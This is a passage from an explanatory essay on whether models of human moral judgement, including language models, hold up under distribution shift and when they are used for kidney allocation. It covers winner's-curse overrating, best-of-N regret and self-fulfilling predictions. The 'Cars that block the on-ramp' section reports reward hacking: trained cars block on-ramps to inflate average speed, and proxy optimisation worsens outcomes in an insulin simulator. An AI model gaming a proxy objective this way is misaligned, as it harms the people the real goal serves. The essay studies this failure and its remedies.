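Here $\pi_g$ is the share of group $g$ in the population and $P_g$ describes that group's choices. In the example, 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% gives the correct 65% without a new survey, as long as the old one included enough people over 50 to estimate their percentage.

An ordinary held-out test can't detect any of these changes, because its cases come from the same survey as the training cases. Holding out a whole group, such as every patient over 60 or every answer from one country, can reveal problems with new cases or new people. But answers collected in one month can't show how people will judge the same patients after a medical advance, or after the model's own decisions have changed which patients are waiting.

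How much accuracy a model loses in deployment depends on how common unfamiliar cases are there. Suppose a model correctly predicts 90% of choices between ordinary patients and 60% of choices involving an unusual one. If unusual patients appear in 2% of the pairs in the survey and 40% of the pairs at the hospital, the model's accuracy is 89% in the survey and 78% at the hospital.

### Thirty scenarios, slightly reworded

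Shift is especially hard to judge for language models because nobody outside the companies that build them knows exactly what is in the enormous amount of text they learned from. That text may well include published moral surveys. In 2023, Dillion and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, to rate 464 moral scenarios from earlier psychology studies. Its ratings correlated .95 with people's average ratings, which encouraged the idea that a language model could replace some human participants.

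Another team later tested whether this agreement would hold under small changes of wording that greatly changed the meaning. They wrote second versions of 30 of the scenarios. In one scenario, a person works on a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners, and in the second version the prisoners are rightfully convicted. In another, closing a lift door on an elderly neighbour became closing it on an elderly mosquito.

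The researchers then asked 374 Americans to rate either the originals or the new versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). The instructions said that some of the behaviour might seem bizarre and that this was not a mistake. The researchers gave the same instructions, along with some example ratings, to four language models, including Centaur, a version of Llama tuned on psychology experiments. They repeated each query ten times.

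| | Correlation with people, original wording | Correlation with people, new wording | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | | | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | .97 | .46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | .99 | .53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 | .99 | .64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | .99 | .61 | 1.25 |

People's average rating of the prisoner campaign fell from 2.60 to −1.35 when the convictions became rightful, while GPT-4o-mini's went from 3.86 to 3.81. GPT-4o-mini's average rating did not change sign in any of the 30 scenarios.

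A model could get the near-perfect correlations in the first column just by sorting good deeds from bad ones. People rated every original scenario as clearly good or clearly bad, so a rule that gave each good deed +1 and each bad deed −1 would correlate .99 with their average ratings. Such sorting may also partly explain the .95 that Dillion and colleagues found.

The second column should also be compared with a baseline. Human ratings of the original scenarios correlated .54 with human ratings of the new ones, so using the old ratings as predictions, without considering the new wording, would have done as well as GPT-4o-mini and better than GPT-3.5. Llama and Centaur did slightly better than this baseline, but with only 30 scenarios, a correlation of .61 is statistically compatible with a true value anywhere from about .3 to .8.

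Greater disagreement among people about the new scenarios, some of which are silly, can't explain the gap, because about 187 people rated each version, enough to estimate most averages to within about 0.3 points. However, the researchers wrote the new versions to trip the models up, so the size of the drop doesn't predict how often a model would fail on ordinary new cases. All four models are also more than two years old, and a current one may well distinguish rightful from wrongful convictions. The experiment is strong evidence for the narrower claim that a model can match people almost perfectly on familiar moral questions while barely responding to a change that matters.

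### Changing when nothing has changed

A model can also fail in the opposite way, by changing its judgement when the meaning of the dilemma stays the same. Takemoto gave several language models dilemmas in the style of the Moral Machine and found that they shared some human preferences, such as saving people over animals. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that such results depended on how the researchers presented the options. Changing the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to change the answers, and Oh and Demberg wrote that the earlier conclusions "cannot be upheld".

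Newer models still have some of this trouble. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4 on moral dilemmas with a scale of possible answers, and used another model to reword a fifth of the dilemmas in two ways. Depending on the model, the most common answer was the same under all three wordings in only 50% to 75% of these dilemmas, but their order along the scale hardly changed, with rank correlations of at least .87. This would be good enough for some purposes, such as finding the cases that a committee is most likely to reject, but much less reassuring to a patient whose place depended on a single close comparison.

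A changed answer isn't always a mistake. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that making a narrator more self-critical flipped the models' verdicts in 10.5% of scenarios. In one story, the narrator originally asked whether she was being a selfish little sister, but in the edited version she admitted she had messed up. A human reader might reasonably treat this as a confession. Finding out whether a model is too easily swayed requires showing people both versions and measuring how much their verdicts change.

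### Centaur and experiments it had not seen

Centaur was designed to predict human behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words, including experiments it was not trained on. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) built it by tuning Llama 3.1 on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments, written out as text. Each transcript contains the instructions, what the participant saw on each trial and what they chose. The model predicts each choice from everything that precedes it in the transcript.

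Centaur predicted the choices of participants left out of the tuning data better than existing cognitive models, which psychologists had built for particular tasks. Binz and colleagues also changed the tasks. One test replaced the spaceships in the story with magic carpets, another gave participants three options instead of two, and a third used logical reasoning, a kind of experiment missing from the tuning data. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the untuned Llama did. These tests are much harder than a random held-out portion, and few models of moral choices have been put through similar ones.

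Critics replied that predicting the next choice can be easier than it looks. If someone repeats her previous choice 90% of the time, a model that copies her last answer will be 90% accurate without using the question. If the same model has to complete the experiment without her answers to copy, it will repeat its first choice every time.

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur on three tasks. Centaur predicted people's next choices well, but the behaviour it generated by itself differed systematically from human behaviour. The paper does not criticise Centaur for being hard to interpret. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold, and an opaque model of people could be just as useful if its behaviour were realistic.

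Xie and Zhu suggested in 2025 that Centaur's accuracy might come from a shortcut of this kind. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) makes their charge precise by dividing a transcript into the instructions $I$, the stimuli $S$, the feedback $F$ and the participant's past choices $C$. In its strongest form, the charge is that past choices already contain everything useful for predicting the next one:

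$$C_{t+1} \perp \{I, S, F\} \mid C_{1:t}$$

The strong version of this claim is that the rest of the transcript adds nothing once the model has the earlier choices. A weaker version is that the model uses the transcript's regular layout but not the meaning of its sentences. According to the same paper, existing studies have partly tested the strong version and have not tested the weaker one.

This matters for kidney allocation because a hospital would have no earlier answers to give the model, which would have to compare two patients from their descriptions alone. Any accuracy that came from copying a participant's habits would disappear, and a test that predicts each answer from the previous ones would not show that loss.

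Other researchers are more favourable. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) says that data generated by models like Centaur are often hard to distinguish from human behaviour. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), which is otherwise critical, discusses an experiment in which some people plan two steps ahead and others repeat choices that were rewarded. When Centaur ran through this experiment by itself, it reproduced the human mixture of planning and repeating, although it has no explicit mechanism for planning. Its ability to generate realistic behaviour seems to vary from task to task.

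*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism and would probably fit any data with enough regularity, whether or not they came from people. Roberts and Pashler made much the same objection to flexible theories. The lack of a mechanism matters even to someone who wants predictions rather than explanations, because a known mechanism is one of the few grounds for trusting a model where nobody has tested it.

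Later work by the Centaur team partly addresses this. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled a dataset 3.5 times larger, with nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 people. On new tasks not used in its tuning, Centaur's predictions of people improved by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. The standard error was 0.10, so the true average is probably between about 0.1 and 0.5. This is decent evidence that the tuning taught Centaur something general. But the test again measures how well the model predicts recorded responses within a transcript, so it doesn't address the complaint about behaviour that Centaur generates itself.

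In the same study, Binz and colleagues compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with the assistants companies make by training them further. The assistants were almost always worse at predicting people. In the Qwen family, the gap rose from 0.02 standard deviations in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, even though the base models kept improving. Training an assistant to give correct answers may remove human biases the base model had picked up. A hospital that upgraded to the newest assistant therefore couldn't assume that the assistant's answers had moved closer to the public's.

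Telling the models about the person answering, including age, gender, nationality and education, changed the accuracy of individual predictions by between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically nothing. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to survey one population and then predict another's choices by describing its members to the model.

A fitted model is more likely to hold in a new case that is close to its tuning data. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) used Centaur's simulated choices to find theories that also held for people. The paper suggests three reasons this worked: the task closely resembled one in the tuning data, participants received no feedback, and each question was independent of the previous one. A kidney survey shares the last two features. For tasks far from the tuning data, the paper recommends going back to human participants.

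### Do simple formulas travel better?

Economists have measured transfer more systematically, using choices between gambles. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2022) fitted models to some sets of choices and tested them on others, treating each set as a separate domain. Standard economic formulas transferred more reliably than two black-box algorithms, which are flexible methods whose workings are hard to interpret.

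*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* traces the difference to the gambles. The black boxes predicted better within a single domain but lost that lead across domains, and the formulas had an advantage precisely when the new domain contained different gambles from the old one. A team choosing between the two by held-out accuracy within one domain would have picked the black box, even though the formula would have predicted better once the gambles changed.

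A decision tree is a flexible model that sorts patients with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether they are under 45. If it is fitted to choices between kidney patients aged 30 to 70, it has to treat a ten-year-old exactly like a 30-year-old, because it cannot learn a split below age 30. A logistic formula fitted to the same choices extends its straight line and scores the child higher than the 30-year-old. If people do favour children, the formula will do better, but only because the modeller's assumption of a straight line happened to be right.

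The economists' formulas draw on decades of theory about how people treat risk. The usual moral formula, a weighted sum, is simple mostly for convenience, and the kidney interviews suggest that many people don't reason that way. So the result is a reason to test simple formulas alongside flexible ones, but it doesn't show that a simple moral formula will work in cases unlike those it was fitted to. The same review says more work is needed to find out how widely the pattern holds.

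Flexible models can also learn the peculiarities of a dataset. Tobias Thomas and colleagues showed this in 2024 with neural networks trained on choices13k, a large online dataset of people's choices between gambles. In some questions, one gamble was better than the other in every respect. Online participants picked the worse one surprisingly often, which suggested that many were answering carelessly. Networks trained on these data learned this pattern too and predicted laboratory participants' choices poorly.

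Thomas and colleagues then trained a network on laboratory choices and added a separate component for random error. This model predicted the choices of choices13k participants better than any other model that had not been trained on that dataset. This worked because the researchers had a theory of how the two groups differed. Someone moving a kidney model from paid online participants to a hospital's own patients would need a similar theory, which could be wrong.

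### Language models and the kidney survey

Nobody deliberately fitted general-purpose language models to kidney surveys, so testing them on these surveys is a way to see whether agreement on easy moral questions extends to hard ones. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) tested nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, with questions from three earlier studies of people.

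The first set had 14 pairs of patients who differed in age, drinking or number of dependents. The researchers gave each model all 14 pairs 60 times. When only age or only drinking differed, the models nearly always agreed with the human majority. When only dependents differed, some did not, and Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the patient with fewer. Across all the pairs, 17% of human answers went against the majority. For the models, the figure ranged from 0.2% to 6%.

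Dickerson and colleagues then used the 28 pairs from Freedman's survey. All the models ranked the same two patients highest and the same two lowest as the 289 participants did, but many put light drinking ahead of youth, while the participants put youth first. The two DeepSeek models picked the younger patient regardless of drinking or health. The participants usually favoured the younger patient too, but not if that patient drank heavily and had a history of cancer.

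The third set came from Boerstler and colleagues. On the pairs where more than 90% of people agreed, the models chose the same option as the majority. On the controversial pairs, most of the models often matched the human minority. They weighted years of life gained and hours of work after the transplant more heavily than people did, and waiting time less heavily. A test containing mostly easy pairs would not have shown this, and the hard pairs are the ones a hospital might want help with.

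The models in this study date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may have different priorities. It is also debatable whether a model should reproduce human disagreement. Dickerson and colleagues compare many answers from one model with answers from many people because, they argue, a hospital would consult one model repeatedly. The hospital might even want a model that always gives the majority's answer, but a doctor who sees the same confident answer every time can't tell a pair that nearly everyone agrees on from one that splits the public in half.

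The researchers next added the option of flipping a coin. People used it across the whole range of pairs, but the models hardly ever did. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than the other models. Replacing the coin flip with "Both patients deserve the kidney", or with a request for more information, made little difference for most of the models.

Tuning on human answers helped. Dickerson and colleagues took 132 people who had each judged 40 pairs, tuned four smaller language models on 30 answers from each person, and tested them on the remaining ten. Qwen-3-14B did best, going from 58% of choices correct to 77%, and from 45% to 66% when a coin flip was a third option. However, a decision tree fitted only to the same answers got 78% and 64%, so the language model's pretraining gave it no clear advantage over a much simpler method.

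The improvement from 58% to 77% is also in ordinary held-out accuracy on the same 132 people, so it doesn't show that the tuned model would do better with new people, new features or real patients.

After tuning, the models did use the coin, but more than 60% of their flips fell on questions where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the questions where the person had flipped. Dickerson and colleagues conclude from this that the models failed to learn when indecision is appropriate. They may be right, but the figures don't prove it, because the models had no information about who was answering. Suppose people flip the coin on a quarter of pairs, with no pattern to which ones. A model that flipped at the right rate would still miss 75% of their flips, and 75% of its own would fall on questions where the person had made a choice. A better test would group similar pairs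 and compare how often people and the model flip in each group.

Another possible remedy is to tell the model which moral principles to apply. *Experimenting on the psychology of LLMs* (Roth, 2026) cites an experiment by Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim on trolley problems and similar dilemmas. GPT-4 gave utilitarian answers, and an instruction to decide by duties instead had essentially no effect. The smaller reasoning model o3-mini followed that instruction but did not balance duties against consequences when asked to. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a more recent model, came closest to human answers. Written instructions can evidently change a model's answers, but someone still has to check the new answers.

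### Tests to run beforehand

A designer can look for many of these problems before any patient is involved. The easiest way is to write two lists of altered cases. In the first, the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. For example, the patients swap places, "Patient A" becomes "Patient 1", or "has two children" becomes "is a parent of two". The model's answers to these should stay the same. In the second, a small edit changes something that matters, such as turning a patient who drinks heavily into one who stopped ten years ago.

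The second list requires new answers from people, to test whether the model's verdicts shift as far as theirs and in the same direction. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) collects several kinds of change known to alter human verdicts, including how the outcome is framed, how emotional the story is and how closely the people in it are related. The designer should also report how well the old human answers predict the new ones. GPT-4o-mini's correlation of .53 might have seemed moderately successful if the old answers' correlation of .54 had not been reported.

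A formula that doesn't take text as input doesn't need to be tested on reworded cases, but testing it on edited patient profiles is just as important. If its only input about alcohol is the number of daily drinks before diagnosis, ten years of sobriety can't change its output, and a single test question would reveal this.

Testing a model on whole groups left out of the fitting predicts how it will do on new cases and new people better than testing it on randomly left-out answers. For example, the designer fits the model without any patients over 60, then tests it on them, and does the same for each country, hospital or type of scenario. The economists' transfer study shows how to turn results like these into a forecast. Suppose a team fits a model at one hospital and measures its error at nine others. If a tenth test hospital is like another random draw from the same pool, each of the ten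 is equally likely to have the highest error, so the chance that the new one does is one in ten. If the team had measured the error at only three other hospitals, the chance would be one in four.

The forecast depends on the new hospital being like a draw from the pool. Data from nine teaching hospitals in rich cities can't guarantee that this is true of a rural clinic. The economists' method can allow for some departure from this assumption, but not a large one.

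Even a well-tested model will sometimes meet a patient unlike any in its data, and software can flag such patients and pass them to a person. Checking each feature separately is not enough. Imagine a survey where older patients usually gain fewer years of life from a transplant, with a correlation of −.9 between age and years gained. A young patient with a second serious illness might have an ordinary age and an ordinary number of years gained, yet the combination would be very rare. A standard measure of distance takes the correlation $\rho$ into account:

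$$D^2 = \frac{z_1^2 - 2\rho z_1 z_2 + z_2^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

Here $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the patient's age and years gained, each measured in standard deviations from the average. A young patient who gains many years ($z_1 = -1.5$, $z_2 = 1.5$) has a $D^2$ of 2.4, close to the average of 2. A young patient who gains few years ($z_1 = -1.5$, $z_2 = -1.5$) has a $D^2$ of 45. A formula based on age and one based on life-years would give opposite answers only for the second patient, so that case is worth having a person review.

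Flags are less reliable for models that read free text. The campaign for rightfully convicted prisoners differs by only a few letters from the one for wrongfully convicted prisoners, so a measure based on wording would rate it as thoroughly familiar. Flags also miss changes in people's judgement, because the patients look the same as before. The only way to detect those changes is to ask new participants some of the original questions every year or so, and after any major change in treatment, and check whether the answers have shifted by more than the usual noise.

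## What changes when the model makes decisions instead of predicting them?

Tests on unfamiliar patients and repeat surveys measure how well a model scores cases that someone else picked. Once the scores determine who gets a kidney, the highest-scoring cases matter most, and a very high score is more likely than an average one to be too high. Using the model also changes what people do, and therefore the data available for checking it later.

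### The winner is usually overrated

Suppose a hospital has 100 candidates for one kidney. The true value of a candidate's claim is the score the public would give it after careful thought, and the model's score is that value plus an error. True values and errors are independent and normally distributed, each with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one point. For a candidate picked at random, the model's score is as likely to be too high as too low.

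The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, so the top score averages 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.5. To find what the winner is really worth, write $\sigma_v$ for the spread of the true values and $\sigma_e$ for the spread of the errors:

$$E[\text{true value} \mid \text{score}] = \frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2+\sigma_e^2}\times \text{score} = \frac{1}{2}\times\text{score}$$

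The winning candidate is therefore worth about 1.8 on average, and the other 1.8 points are error.

| Number of candidates | Winner's score | Winner's true value | True value of the best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that when a decision-maker picks the option with the highest estimated value, that estimate tends to be too high, even if the estimates are unbiased. If three options are all worth zero and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. With 30 such options, it averages about 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

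Choosing by score is still far better than choosing at random, and in this example more candidates always help. But the held-out accuracy doesn't show how much the model will overrate the winner. This model would pick the better of two random candidates 75% of the time, close to the accuracy of the simple formulas for the Moral Machine.

The example also understates the problem, because normally distributed errors are rarely very large. Suppose that one record in 1,000 contains a typing error, such as 44 dependent children instead of 4, and that each child adds half a point. That patient's score is 20 points too high. On random pairs, the model's accuracy falls by only about 0.05 percentage points, too little for an ordinary test to detect. With 10 candidates, the winner's average true value is still about 1.1, and with 100 it is 1.6. With 1,000 candidates, there is a 63% chance that at least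 one has a typing error and wins because of it. The average true value then drops to about 1.0, so the hospital would do slightly better by using the model to choose among only ten candidates drawn at random.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves more general results of this kind. If the errors are independent of true value and very large ones are rare enough, stronger optimisation can increase true value without limit. If very large errors are more common, a decision rule can score extremely high with almost no gain in true value, even under a standard penalty for departing from earlier behaviour.

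### A small average error can allow a large loss

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how bad this can get. They studied a common way of improving a language model's answers, which is to generate $N$ answers, score them with a fitted reward model and keep the one with the top score. The reward model's error, $\varepsilon$, is the square root of its average squared error on answers drawn in the usual way. Regret is how much worse the chosen answer is, on average, than what a good way of choosing would have produced. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they prove that there are cases where

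$$E\big[(\hat r - r)^2\big] \le \varepsilon^2 \quad\text{and yet}\quad \text{regret} \ge \varepsilon\sqrt{N}$$

Here $r$ is an answer's true value and $\hat r$ is its score.

The square root comes from concentrating all the error in a few options. Suppose 99 options in 100 are worth 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 and are scored correctly, while the remaining one is worth 0 but gets a score of 1. The average squared error is 0.01, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. Someone who picks the highest-scoring of 100 random options has a 63% chance of getting a worthless one. The true value of their pick averages 0.33, compared with 0.89 for an option picked at random.

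This is a worst case, and a model with the same $\varepsilon$ may do no harm. If its error is at most 0.1 on every option, the top-scoring option is at most 0.2 worse than the best one. But checking every option is rarely possible, and a held-out test measures only the average error.

Huang and colleagues also describe weaker conditions under which a small average error does limit the loss. Good options must be reasonably common among those the model was tested on, a condition they call coverage. The number of options, $N$, must be large enough to include a good one but small enough that it is unlikely to include a badly overrated one. With a well-chosen $N$, the regret shrinks towards zero as $\varepsilon$ does, but the right $N$ depends on quantities the designer usually doesn't know.

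A more pessimistic alternative chooses at random among the high-scoring options instead of always taking the top one. A parameter limits how strongly it can favour options that were rare in the original distribution, which keeps the regret bounded however large the number of options, $N$, becomes. In an experiment with school maths problems, picking the top-scoring answer improved accuracy at first as $N$ grew, then made it worse. Accuracy under the pessimistic rule did not decline in this way. A hospital might find it hard to explain to a patient why it picked at random among the top candidates, though some people defend the use of lotteries in medicine.

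### Cars that block the on-ramp

A system that can invent its own plans optimises harder than one that chooses from a fixed list, and it has far more ways to find an overrated plan. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studied a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help to regulate the flow of human drivers. The goal was to shorten everyone's journeys, and the system maximised average speed as a proxy. Higher average speed goes with shorter journeys among ordinary drivers, but the trained cars learned to block the on-ramps, so motorway traffic moved quickly while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.

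Laidlaw and colleagues found the same thing in all five of their test environments, including simulators of a pandemic and of insulin treatment for diabetes. In each, the substitute goal correlated with the real one under ordinary behaviour, but a system that maximised it without restraint did worse on the real goal than the ordinary behaviour had. In the insulin simulator, where the substitute goal prioritised saving money on insulin, the score on the real goal fell from about −73,000 to −599,000.

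Designing a perfectly safe substitute for the real goal is nearly impossible. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a substitute goal unhackable if doing better on it can never mean doing worse on the real one. When the system may adopt any policy, including random ones, only a rescaled copy of the real goal meets this standard, according to Laidlaw and colleagues' summary.

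A more practical approach is to limit how far the new decisions may depart from the old ones. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the model's scores and the true values under the old decisions. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$\text{true gain} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\text{gain in score} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where both gains are in standard deviations and $\chi^2$ measures how much the new decisions differ from the old ones. In the simulators, adding a penalty based on this measure led to better results than the ordinary behaviour in every environment. The penalty worked best when it covered the situations the system ended up in as well as its individual actions, because small changes in each insulin dose could add up to dangerous glucose levels.

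### What if there are only two patients?

A defender of the kidney model can reply that it only compares two patients whom doctors have already found suitable, or breaks a tie. It doesn't generate the options, so it has little chance to search for ones it scores wrongly.

For a single choice between two patients, this reply is largely right. Held-out accuracy on pairs measures almost exactly the task the model will perform, provided the pairs are similar. The formula above supports it too. When the model picks the top score out of $N$ random candidates, $\chi^2$ is $N^2/(2N-1) - 1$. The correlation in the hospital example is 0.71, which gives these guarantees:

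| Number of candidates | Guaranteed gain over a random pick | Actual gain with normal errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 1.09 |
| 100 | none | 1.77 |

The guarantee holds for up to 12 candidates, whatever the pattern of errors, as long as the scores remain normally distributed and the correlation stays at 0.71. With 100 candidates, the actual gain may still be large, as it is in the last column, but the correlation alone isn't enough to rule out a loss.

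Close calls also look less worrying because the winning option is overrated most when a wrong choice matters least. In a 2007 correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler give results for three options with evenly spaced true values. When all three are equal, the winner is overrated by 0.85, but any choice is equally good. When neighbouring options are three points apart, the winner is overrated by only 0.07 and is the right choice 98% of the time.

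The argument about close calls applies less well to tie-breaking in a kidney exchange. Sets of swaps that tie on the number of transplants may include patients who differ greatly in other ways. There may also be many tied sets. If an exchange has 20 separate places where either of two patients could be matched, there are more than a million possible sets. Choosing the best set amounts to making 20 choices between two patients, so the overrating in each choice stays small, but it adds up to 8 points. When the swaps depend on one another, the algorithm may have wider choices than these.

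Repeated use is a bigger problem for the defender. In the hospital example, each error happens by chance, so different people benefit and lose over many decisions. But a formula's errors come from its weights, so it repeats them. If a wrong weight reverses one tie in ten, then in every 1,000 ties, 100 patients lose a place they should have had, and all of them may be the same type of patient. The model in Freedman and colleagues' simulations strongly favoured some types of patient over others, even when it was used only to break ties.

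How much protection a short list gives also depends on who writes it. If staff use the same model to narrow 1,000 patients down to two, those two are already the product of a large selection. If a language model drafts thousands of allocation policies and the fitted model scores them, the winning draft may contain something no survey participant ever considered. With normally distributed errors, the overrating grows slowly, from 1.1 points with 10 options to 2.3 with 1,000. In the worst case, it grows with the square root of the number of options. When a system can generate its own options, neither calculation has a fixed number of options to use. The new options may also be unlike anything in the tests, so deployment itself can worsen any shift that already existed.

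### Human choices that echo the model

The obvious way to check a model after launch is to measure how often people agree with it, but this can overstate how well it predicts their own judgments, because they may be following its advice. Suppose a transplant panel reads the model's advice before each decision. In half the cases, the members follow it. In the other half, they make up their own minds and agree with it 75% of the time. The recorded agreement is 87.5% (50% plus half of 75%), which is 12.5 points higher than when the members decide for themselves, even though the model hasn't changed.

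Retraining on the panel's decisions makes this worse. Suppose 60% of the panel's independent judgements in one type of case favour the younger patient, so the model always recommends the younger one. If the panel again defers to the model half the time, the records show 80% support, and the next model is trained on data that make the question look nearly settled. If opinion later shifts until only 40% favour the younger patient, the records still show 70%. Even if independent support fell to zero, recorded support would be 50%, so the records would never show a majority for the older patient.

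How far doctors would defer to a moral model is uncertain, and the 50% is an assumption. But the match runs behind the new American lung score are a real example of decision records shaped by an earlier rule.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes this as a cycle in which a model's predictions influence the world, which then supplies the data for the next model. Social scientists have long worried about this. As *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts, the economist Oskar Morgenstern thought that any authoritative economic forecast would change the behaviour it predicted and so make itself wrong. Later scholars replied that a forecaster can in principle find a prediction that remains correct after people react to it, as long as small changes in the prediction cause only small changes in the outcome.

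*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that accurate prediction is always possible, however the predictions affect people, but also shows that such predictions are often undesirable. For example, if a panel follows every recommendation a model makes, the model predicts the panel's decisions perfectly, even if it takes off 15 points for a foreign name.

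The people being scored will react as well. Suppose patients learn that heavy drinking before diagnosis lowers their priority. Some may drink less, which is good for them, but others may report one drink a month instead of five a day. The model scores false reports the same way as true ones, so the penalty falls on heavy drinkers who answer honestly. The survey participants took each description as true, so their answers don't show how they would treat a claim that patients had a strong reason to falsify.

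### A prediction that makes itself true

Some models look more accurate after launch because they have harmed people. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example from cancer care. A medical centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer to ease their symptoms. Because the treatment has side effects, the centre decides to reserve it for those likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre is withholding it from the patients it would have helped most.

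To see what happens to the model's accuracy, suppose, as an invented example, that the two groups are the same size and radiotherapy makes no difference to patients with slow-growing tumours. AUC, a common measure of accuracy, is the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for guesswork and 1 for a perfect ranking.

| | Survival, slow-growing tumours | Survival, fast-growing tumours | AUC |
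|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | 60% | 40% | 0.60 |
| Only slow-growing tumours treated | 60% | 20% | 0.71 |

For every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours, 20 more die within six months. These deaths widen the gap between the groups, which raises the AUC.

The same rise in AUC would have accompanied a benefit to patients if the centre had previously treated nobody and the treatment had helped the patients with a good prognosis. van Amsterdam and colleagues list eight such combinations, and in half of them AUC improves when patients are harmed or worsens when they benefit. Their results assume a single yes-or-no feature, an old policy of treating everyone or no one, and an unchanged mix of patients. Real hospitals are more complicated, but the example shows that a good AUC after deployment can't establish that a model is safe.

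The model in this example would fail a calibration check, which compares predicted probabilities with outcomes, because it predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. But a successful model can fail the same check. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns of septic shock. Doctors treat the patients it flags, many of them never go into shock, and the model appears to have exaggerated the risk. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after launch can't have changed treatment for any group that the treatment affects, so it was useless for deciding on treatment.

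Retraining can reinforce a harmful prediction. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that reserves ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, for patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10%. A model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure and an earlier stem-cell transplant, so the patient doesn't get ECMO and dies. After several years of such deaths, the retrained model predicts a 0% chance for similar patients. The treatment may have improved in the meantime, but the hospital has no data that would show it.

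When people's moral judgements depend on beliefs about outcomes, a model that acts on those judgements could help make the beliefs come true. Some of the people interviewed about kidney allocation counted drinking against a patient because they expected the transplant to do worse. If a model acts on that view, former drinkers wait longer, arrive for surgery in poorer health and may well do worse. People who see those results may then feel more justified in penalising drinkers, and a model fitted to the next survey may count drinking even more heavily against patients.

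### How to check a model that is already deciding

It is easy to measure how much the model overrates winners. The designer can let the model choose from batches of realistic size, then ask new participants to judge both the winners and a random sample of patients from the same batches, without seeing the scores. In the hospital example, the average error would be about zero for the random patients and 1.8 points for the winners, a gap large enough to detect with a few dozen winners. Catching rare typing errors would require a much larger sample, or a rule that a person checks every extreme score.

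Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards the average before choosing, with less reliable estimates moved further. In the hospital example this halves every score, which removes the disappointment but leaves the same winner. The adjustment can change the decision when some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose one patient scores 2.0 with a typical error of 0.5, and another with an unusual combination of features scores 3.0 with a typical error of 1.5. The adjusted scores are 1.6 and 0.9, so the first patient is chosen. Mudd (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, reports that an adjustment of this kind reduced the bias better than existing methods in evaluations at Meta. Such adjustments can correct only for the kinds of error the analyst has allowed for, which probably don't include a typing error of 40 children.

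Because panel members may defer to the model, some human judgements need to be collected without its influence. In a random share of cases, members could record their own choice before they see the advice. This would not harm patients, because the panel can still use the advice afterwards. With 400 such judgements, an estimate of 60% support has a margin of error of about five points, so a fall to 40% would be obvious. Comparing members' choices before and after they see the advice also measures deference. If they agree with the model 75% of the time before and 87.5% of the time after, the advice has changed the choice of half of those who would have disagreed. Only the independent judgements should be used for retraining.

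Even judgments made with the model's advice hidden may not stay independent of it for long. A doctor who has read the advice every day for three years has probably absorbed some of the model's priorities and will apply them even when it is hidden. It would be wise to include some people who have never used the model, and to give them a few of the original survey questions too.

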